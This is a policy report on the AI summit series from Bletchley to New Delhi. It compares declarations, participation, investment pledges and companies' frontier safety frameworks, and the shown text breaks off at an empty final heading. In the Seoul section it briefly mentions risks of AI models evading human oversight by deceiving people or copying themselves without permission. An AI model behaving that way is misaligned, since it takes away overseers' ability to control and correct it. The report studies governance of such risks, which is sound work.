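# AI summits: governance outcomes, investment pledges and Global South participation

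## What AI summits are and how their results can be judged

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology executives and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The first was held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. New Delhi was the first summit in the Global South, a political label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Geneva will host the next summit in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to host one in 2028.

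| Date | Host | Name | Approximate size | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 150 people | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU); a scientific report on AI risks |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit | 20 governments on the official list | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); safety promises from 16 companies |
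| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people | Paris statement (about 60 countries and regional bodies, without the US and UK) |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | 600,000 visitors | New Delhi Declaration (92 countries and two international bodies); promises from 13 companies |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the UAE | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come | Still to come |
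| 2028 | UAE | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |

The summit sizes in the table measure different things. The UK Government planned for around 100 participants at Bletchley Park, according to its advance guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), and its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put the final number at about 150. The Seoul figure comes from the UK Government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), although 27 countries signed the ministers' statement there, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The New Delhi figure comes from *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. That summit included an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, and those who sat in on talks between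 governments can only have been a small part of the crowd.

Country counts are a safer guide. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), compared with more than 100 in Paris, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. By that measure, the big increase in participation came in Paris.

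### How a summit works

The AI summit series has no treaty or charter, no fixed membership, and no permanent secretariat to keep records and follow up on past promises. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the choice of host as ad hoc, unlike the G7, where countries take turns in a fixed order, and the UN climate conferences, where countries bid.

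Geneva is a fair example of how summit hosts are chosen. In January 2026 the Swiss cabinet confirmed that it intended to host and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit and the UAE the one after, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The UAE will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). In August the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced the dates in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

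The host decides a summit's theme, agenda and guest list, including how many guests to invite. The UK wanted Bletchley to include "a small number of countries" that had already done some thinking on the subject. The Seoul hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session, as CSIS notes in *The AI Seoul Summit*. In Velasco and colleagues' view, a head of government will put effort and prestige into an event they can shape, and negotiators can use that visibility to get promises from other governments and companies. The drawback is less continuity, since format and results vary with the host, and later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the first ones did.

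Much of the discussion at AI summits is by invitation only. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that the second day has consistently gone to closed-door talks between governments and industry, with very few other people present. Satellite events, which sometimes have official recognition, take place alongside the main programme. CSIS put the number in Paris at around 100 over ten days, and found that investors and other attendees seemed to be at separate summits.

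AI summits mostly produce documents. Governments endorse a declaration, a statement of shared views and aims. Companies, and sometimes governments, make voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Summits also produce investment pledges, announced intentions to spend that may or may not lead to a contract or a finished building. At New Delhi, these pledges passed $200 billion. Nothing signed at a summit so far is legally binding. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), the closing passage of the New Delhi Declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding guidelines.

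### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Each summit's title reflects its host's priorities. In 2023 the British government was focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It was particularly concerned that someone would use such a system to help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack, or that people would lose control of the system itself. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums to avoid duplicating their work. It was also launching the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks.

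South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. Some observers complained that this diluted the focus on safety, the one thing that had set Bletchley apart. CSIS thought the complaint had some merit but still counted the Seoul summit as a success, largely because ten countries and the EU agreed there to link their safety institutes in a network.

France replaced "safety" with "action", which in practice meant getting people and firms to adopt AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the official aims as wide access to safe and independent AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. President Emmanuel Macron also had national aims, which were to attract investors and have France seen as Europe's leader in AI. CSIS judged that inviting more than 1,000 people served these national aims well but made agreement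 much harder.

India chose "impact", under the themes of people, planet and progress. According to Singh and colleagues, the government wanted to shift discussion from who builds the most capable model to whether AI reaches farms, clinics and schools, and to be recognised as the steward of a "third way" between the major AI powers. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute described the same ambition but saw a tension in it, because India was claiming strategic autonomy while depending on large technology companies for critical infrastructure.

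The change was less complete than the titles suggest. Participants at Bletchley already discussed developing countries that lack the means to build AI but will feel its effects, and the UK Government and its partners announced an £80 million programme there for responsible AI in Africa. The New Delhi summit had a working group on safe and trusted AI. The dispute is about how the order of priorities changed between 2023 and 2026.

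### Who speaks for whom

The AI Now Institute gives good reasons to doubt that the Global South (some authors prefer "Global Majority", which means nearly the same) is a bloc with one set of wishes, as summit hosts often suggest. India advertises itself as the "use case capital" of the world, Rwanda and Nigeria offer themselves as places where companies can scale up their products, and the UAE attracts firms looking for capital for data centres. To a fair extent, these governments compete for the same companies' attention. India also exports software platforms to other countries in the group, so it is a vendor to some of the countries it offers to speak for. Within each country, a ministry that wants a data centre, a town that shares its water supply with one, and the workers who label data for a foreign AI company may also want quite different things from a summit.

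The term "Global South" is loosely defined. AI Now includes the UAE, but the income-based definition used here excludes it because it is a rich country. Under this definition, the 2028 summit in the UAE will not be a second summit in the Global South.

Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, unions and research charities. Grassroots groups are the part of civil society made up of, or answerable to, the people affected, such as a workers' union or a community association. Attendance lists can obscure this distinction. The UK Government list for Seoul, for example, includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the Future of Life Institute under "academia and civil society". These research and advocacy organisations have expertise, but affected workers such as data labellers in Nairobi have no say in who runs them.

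### Three views of the series

Velasco and colleagues argue that summits drive action. They wrote before the Paris summit, so they could draw only on Bletchley and Seoul, both of which they considered successes. In their view, no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems, since the G7, the OECD and the UN all cover AI more broadly. Regular summits also set deadlines. At Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise to present their risk-management plans in Paris. They argue that attention from presidents and prime ministers also gives safety teams inside AI companies more influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on summit promises, which would be a route from voluntary commitments towards legal rules.

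The claim about safety teams is hard to check from outside. The memo also comes from people close to the summits. Two of its thirty authors work at Google DeepMind, and another, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo.

The AI Now Institute sees "the illusion of progress" in the same promises. It argues that governments give voluntary promises legitimacy by treating them as an achievement, which lets companies carry on as before when enforceable rules are needed. The promises also focus on a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems, and cover jobs, competition and children's online safety much less. AI Now asks whether civil society should take part in the summits at all, since campaigns against the industry are most effective at national and local level, but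 it does not recommend a boycott. It grants that Bletchley's focus on future catastrophe provoked a heated debate about present harms, and that critics could make use of the public-interest theme in Paris. AI Now's argument is strongest if voluntary promises take the place of binding rules, and weaker if there would have been neither without the summits.

Singh and colleagues mostly argue about what a summit should be for. They hold that New Delhi established wide access and development as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation", and that pursuing them need not wait for answers to the safety questions. One reason they give is that if the leading developers of frontier models shape the rules, the rules may entrench their lead. Carnegie India was a partner to one of the summit's working groups and contributed to its main product, so it is not a neutral judge. But the same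 collection includes an essay criticising the lack of environmental rules for the data centres that companies announced around the summit.

Velasco and colleagues disagree with AI Now about whether voluntary promises change what companies do, and the record since 2023 can partly settle that question. Their dispute with Carnegie India is about what summits should focus on, which evidence about follow-through cannot settle. In their Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues argue for keeping advanced AI at the core, with a smaller group of countries in charge of that part, because a broad agenda draws the summit into other disputes about technology. Carnegie India argues that the narrow agenda neglects the questions that matter most to the countries expected to adopt AI rather than build it. A reader could accept all of Carnegie India's aims and still agree with AI Now about delivery, since a promise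 about development can be as ineffective as one about safety.

### A yardstick for results

AI summits produce results as different as a declaration on catastrophic risk and a charter on access to compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. One way to compare these results is by how binding each one is. The scale below is this report's own, and neither the hosts nor their critics have endorsed it.

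1. **A shared statement.** Governments or companies put their names to common views or aims.
2. **A promise that names who does what by when.** An outsider can later say whether the signatory kept it.
3. **A body with staff and money.** Somebody has the job of doing the work after the delegates go home.
4. **Outside checking.** People who do not answer to the promiser examine what it did and can publish what they find.
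5. **A binding rule.** Breaking it carries a legal penalty.

The Bletchley Declaration is on the first step. The promise that companies made at Seoul to present risk plans in Paris is on the second, and the UK's safety institute is on the third. Some results are harder to place. For example, companies agreed at Bletchley to support independent testing of their next models, but this remains a promise rather than outside checking until somebody runs the tests and is free to report them. No summit has reached the fifth step, although the UK Government summary records that several participants at Bletchley expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing eventually.

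In this report, a governance outcome is a result that changes what governments or companies must do about AI, or what they are checked on. Binding rules and outside checks are governance outcomes. Funded bodies and promises with deadlines can lead to such outcomes, but a statement alone does not.

The scale measures how firm a result is, not how valuable it is, so a statement that shifts a debate can rank below a well-staffed institute that achieves little. It also does not favour safety over development. A fund that shares compute with poorer countries, and has its own staff and published audits, would rank as high as a laboratory that tests frontier models. Investment pledges need separate treatment because even a finished data centre does not change anybody's obligations. Participation does too, because countries can agree on a firm rule while most of the world is absent.

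It is hard to tell whether a summit caused the actions announced there, because a government can announce something it would have done anyway. The UK launched its safety institute at the summit it hosted, which is weak evidence that the summit caused the launch. CSIS reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced safety institutes by the time of the Seoul summit. That other governments followed the UK within seven months is better evidence of the summit's influence, though some of them might have set up institutes anyway.

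## What governments signed: the texts of the declarations

Governments endorsed six texts at the four summits, three at Seoul and one each at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The texts differ in who signed them, which dangers the signatories named, and whether any signatory agreed to act by a set date.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mainly with frontier AI and the two dangers that worried the British hosts, deliberate misuse and loss of control. It also mentions privacy, fairness and human rights, as well as bias and misinformation, which the hosts had wanted to leave to other forums. The original signatories were 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined them almost a year after the summit.

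The strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration is "resolve". The signatories use it four times, each time about working together, supporting research or continuing a dialogue. The only future date they give is 2024, for a further meeting, which took place that year in Seoul.

At Seoul, the leaders signed a declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, a larger group of ministers signed a third text, which described severe risks in more detail than any other in the series. These included models that help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The Australian Government published all three texts together.

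The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is the closest that governments came in any of these texts to the second step of the yardstick, a promise that names who does what by when. It has a task and a date, but "plan" and "ambition" are weak commitments, and no particular government was responsible for the work. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign this one.

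The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it whether anybody had written the proposals. It instead discusses human-centred, rights-based and ethical AI, and the urgency of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own capacity. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

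### The New Delhi Declaration, pillar by pillar

The New Delhi Declaration has a preamble, seven short thematic parts that India called "chakras" or pillars, and a conclusion. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the full text with the list of endorsers. Each pillar follows much the same pattern, in which the signatories agree that something is important and then mention one or more products that the summit's working groups prepared.

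| Pillar | What the signatories favour | Product | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption, with open-source applications where appropriate | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying and scaling up successful uses | Take note |
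| Secure and Trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Recognize its development |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Wider access to knowledge and services | A platform, without a name, for sharing practices | Take note of its development |
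| Human Capital | Training, AI literacy and new skills for workers | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognize that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook |

In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of a document is to acknowledge it without approving or disapproving of it. The signatories "take note" six times and "recognize" something another six times, not counting one "recognizing" at the start of a sentence. The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Eight of the ten products in the table carry the label "voluntary", and the other two are playbooks, which are clearly not rules.

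The New Delhi declaration assigns no task to any government, company or agency, sets no deadline and includes no arrangement for checking progress. The signatories at Bletchley and Seoul wrote down when or where they would next meet, but the New Delhi text does not mention another summit, even though the Swiss president announced the Geneva one that same week. For their own part, the signatories say they will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. They end by saying that they remain committed to their "shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into concrete actions.

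The words "risk", "safety", "human rights" and "governance" never appear in the text. The signatories discuss work only in terms of skills and do not mention job losses. They acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and propose efficiency as the remedy, but set no target for it.

Developing countries' needs shaped most of the New Delhi declaration, after getting about a sentence in the Bletchley one. This supports Singh's (2026) claim, made for Carnegie India, that priorities have changed. A lack of affordable connectivity and shared research infrastructure is a real obstacle for a country that wants to use AI. But the New Delhi declaration is as unspecific about development as it is about security. The signatories name no sum of money, no amount of compute and no country that will provide either, and nothing in the text entitles a government to help with access.

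### Two passages on dangerous systems

The change since 2023 is easiest to see where the two texts cover the same subject. In its passage on frontier risk, the Bletchley Declaration defines frontier systems as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrower systems that could do similar harm. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and gives as one reason for concern that nobody fully understands what these models can do. It assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

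In the New Delhi declaration's paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognize the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The paragraph does not define a dangerous system, give an example of harm, or assign any particular responsibility to developers.

At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". The New Delhi text says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", referring to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and no longer describing the work as urgent.

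Both passages are still on the first step of the yardstick, a shared statement. The Bletchley passage gives developers a responsibility but sets no date, and no government undertakes to check on them. The Trusted AI Commons could put New Delhi on the third step if it had staff and money, but the declaration provides neither, and whether the platform exists is a separate question. The yardstick measures firmness, so it misses most of what changed between the two passages. An outsider could use the Bletchley passage to ask a company whether it had tested its model for help with biological attacks, while the New Delhi passage is not specific enough to support a question like that.

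The declaration contains less about safety than some coverage implied. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), reported a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these risks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by people who took part in the summit, more accurately treats the line about secure and trustworthy AI as a remnant of the older agenda.

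### Who endorsed the New Delhi text

Reports of the number of endorsers differ mostly because the number kept growing. India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). By Saturday there were 88, which Business Today broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN fund for farming in poor countries.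 One more country must therefore have joined after 24 February.

Remarkably, the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed the same text. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it.

The list is weaker on Global South participation. The EU and its 27 members each endorsed the text individually, accounting for 28 of the 92 entries. Only twelve African countries endorsed it: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. South Africa and Nigeria are absent, as is the African Union, which had signed in Paris. More than two dozen of the roughly 118 countries that took part in the summit did not endorse its declaration. The list does not include their reasons. Some governments may have objected to the wording, while others may have had no minister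 in Delhi with authority to sign.

### Did weak wording buy the breadth?

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that the wide endorsement was a bad sign. She pointed to the support of the United States, which had declined to sign in Paris, and concluded that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

The American position gives her a good deal of support. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and led the US delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that AI governance "must be local", and complained that international forums such as the UN's new dialogue on AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. He also warned against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice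 of national self-determination". A day later, his government endorsed the declaration. Its signatories defer to national sovereignty and national laws and promise nothing specific. Endorsing it therefore sacrifices no self-determination, so by Kratsios's own division the declaration seems symbolic.

Brookings interprets Washington's position more charitably, as open to voluntary cooperation and opposed only to binding international rules and new international bodies. Kratsios's speech fits that reading reasonably well. He said that policy frameworks to safeguard the public were necessary for people to trust AI, and he wanted national governments to write them sector by sector.

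Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text was binding, so their subject matter better explains why the United States signed only the second. Kratsios described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The Paris text was titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable" appears anywhere in the New Delhi text. Similar concerns appear there as affordability and energy efficiency, which are easier for a country that sells AI to accept. In the same speech, Kratsios announced new help for developing countries to buy American chips and models. A declaration in favour of wide adoption suits an exporter, so the United States may have liked the text for its contents as well as its omissions.

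The European Union interpreted the same document in nearly the opposite way. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios rejected. Both could sign because the text does not commit them to either position. This is probably the best evidence that broad support depended on weak wording.

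In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley text about catastrophic harm, so plain language about risk does not always drive away the major powers. But the British had invited only a small group, and a different administration was in office in Washington. The Seoul ministers' statement gave more detail about risks and China did not join it, which looks more like a trade-off between precision and breadth of support. However, this is only one case, and the Chinese government could have had other reasons for staying out.

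There is also no sign that India weakened the text during the summit to win more signatures. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version marked "revised" that officials in Brussels had by 10 February, matches the final text apart from small corrections. Three days later, the Council sent governments the same wording as the declaration that the European Commission would endorse. The extra day in Delhi added countries to the list but did not change the text. Officials had also written the 2025 text before leaders arrived to endorse it. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened.

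Any real bargaining over the New Delhi text therefore happened before 10 February, and only earlier drafts could show who asked for what. India may have given up stronger language to get the United States to sign, or it may have wanted a text about adoption and sovereignty from the start, which would fit the themes it had chosen for the summit. The evidence supports the claim that a more demanding text would probably have had fewer signatories, but it does not show that one was ever considered.

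The wording also does not reliably show what each government thinks about safety. The UK signed a declaration that does not contain the word "safety", but shortly before the summit it had released the latest International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that began at Bletchley and that Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. A government can accept a bland text to maintain good relations with the host and pursue its real concerns elsewhere.

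### Whether a non-binding text can grow into a norm

The usual defence of such texts is that binding rules often begin this way. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, considers this defence in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance. He points out that twentieth-century human rights norms grew largely from a deliberate choice to begin with many participants and shallow obligations. On this view, broad participation is worth having early, even if the wording is weak. Broad participation has also been rare in AI governance, so a text backed by 90 countries is at least a departure. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none.

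Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, made a similar case to AFP. He called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that they existed. But he wanted countries to build on them to reach legally binding commitments.

The comparison with human rights fits the New Delhi Declaration least well, because it is difficult to say what a country would have to do to violate it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a treaty, but it listed specific rights, and campaigners could hold governments to that list long before the treaties of 1966 gave it legal force. A norm needs some specific content if it is to become binding later. The Bletchley Declaration has a little in its passage on the responsibility of developers, and the Seoul ministers' statement has more in its description of severe risks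 and its plan for thresholds.

The human rights treaties took 18 years, and Chesterman doubts that the world has that long to settle norms for AI. He observes that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to making their digital laws compatible with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Norms that governments agree on still have to be applied to companies somehow, and the New Delhi signatories left that to "industry-led voluntary measures".

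Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, thinks India's record gives little reason to expect growth of this kind. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), which appeared the day before the summit opened, compares it with the G20 summit that India hosted in 2023. India used that meeting to promote digital public infrastructure, the shared systems a government can use to deliver services to a whole population. The G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and, the Deccan Herald reported, declared that the systems should respect human rights, personal data and privacy. Gupta notes that governance was one of the framework's three components and expressly included human rights and transparency.

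Over the same period, India enacted a data protection law that, in Gupta's view, makes it harder for people in India to obtain information about the systems the G20 framework was meant to make transparent. The law lets the government exempt public bodies without clear limits on that power, and it has no exception for journalists' work. Transparency campaigners say it "fundamentally weakened" the country's right to information law.

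This is one law in one country, described by a committed critic of the government that passed it. India had also been working on data protection for years, so the law is better evidence that the G20 text failed to restrain its own host than that India adopted the text and then went back on it. Two or three years is also probably too short to show the slow growth that Chesterman describes. Still, the case weakens the hope that the New Delhi Declaration's wording will harden by itself, because the G20 text had firmer language on rights and transparency, and the same government was in charge of both summits.

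## What followed: company promises and new institutions

Companies made a firmer promise at the Seoul summit than governments did in any of their texts. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France, almost nine months later.

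The sixteen included the best-known American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the UAE. China's Zhipu was the only one from the Global South. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China signed later.

### What a safety framework had to contain

A safety framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it will recognise and respond to severe risks from its models. The Seoul text has eight numbered commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four form a rough sequence. A company assesses each frontier model before release. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It then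 describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold. If no safeguard would be enough, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes this rule in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the published frameworks.

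The other commitments cover continued investment in these methods, internal accountability, public transparency, and an explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. They can withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm to them would outweigh the public benefit. They can also change their approach if they announce the change and explain it. No government or institute took responsibility for checking any of this, so the promise fairly clearly reaches the second step of the yardstick and no further.

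### Who met the deadline

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR. Ten of those were among the original sixteen, and the others were Magic and Nvidia.

METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that missed the target, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung also count as missing it.

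Just after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had met every component of the promise. It found that most of the sixteen had not, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Meta did have a framework by then, so counting published documents somewhat overstates how well the companies kept their promise.

The Seoul summit was not the source of the idea, nor the reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it. All three already had detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on them. The summit more plausibly influenced the other nine companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit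 approached and opened. Officials were still adding signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the Paris summit opened. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, since the EU was drafting rules at the time, but the deadline is the obvious explanation for the timing.

The effect seems to have ended with the deadline. METR's December list has the same twelve companies as its early edition, from when xAI's framework was still a draft. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026. The summit series has no secretariat to follow up with them, and they have faced little more than bad publicity.

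### What the frameworks are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, assesses what the twelve documents commit each company to do. It scores each company on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for not mentioning it, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. The median overall score was 18%.

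The newest graded review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies. The index covers much more than the frameworks, but gives them a separate grade.

| Company | Signed at or after Seoul | Published a framework | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from Future of Life Institute |
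|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
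| Naver | Yes | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Not scored | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | F |

The percentages look worse than they are because the benchmark is based on practices that nuclear and aviation firms developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. The typical company scores a third of that.

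The frameworks are weakest in areas close to the centre of the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere counts as having published a framework, but its framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment.

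These scores measure documents, so a company with careful engineers but a short document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it affected G42's score.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts who graded the companies could weigh the indicators as they liked, so the exact grades are less reliable than the broad order. For frameworks alone, Zhipu got the same grade as Alibaba, and Mistral did no better than DeepSeek, although neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments. Signing the commitments without having a framework does not seem to have improved a company's grade.

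Both studies found that companies had weakened their promises. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the specific thresholds for cyber capabilities in the company's draft framework, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues found other cases where a company had loosened its wording without clear justification, although the Seoul text allows changes only if the company explains them.

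The 2026 index reports a larger retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. A company may have an honest reason for this, since stopping alone could give a less careful rival the lead. But at Seoul each company promised, with no exception for competition, not to develop or deploy a model above its threshold.

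It is also hard to know whether companies follow their frameworks. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, but it relies partly on the companies' own survey answers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews of compliance and notes that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning them. If the reviewers are independent and can publish their findings, these reviews would reach the fourth step of the yardstick.

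At the earlier Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At least some companies have since improved. OpenAI, for example, received praise in the 2026 index for strong external testing.

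### From promise to law

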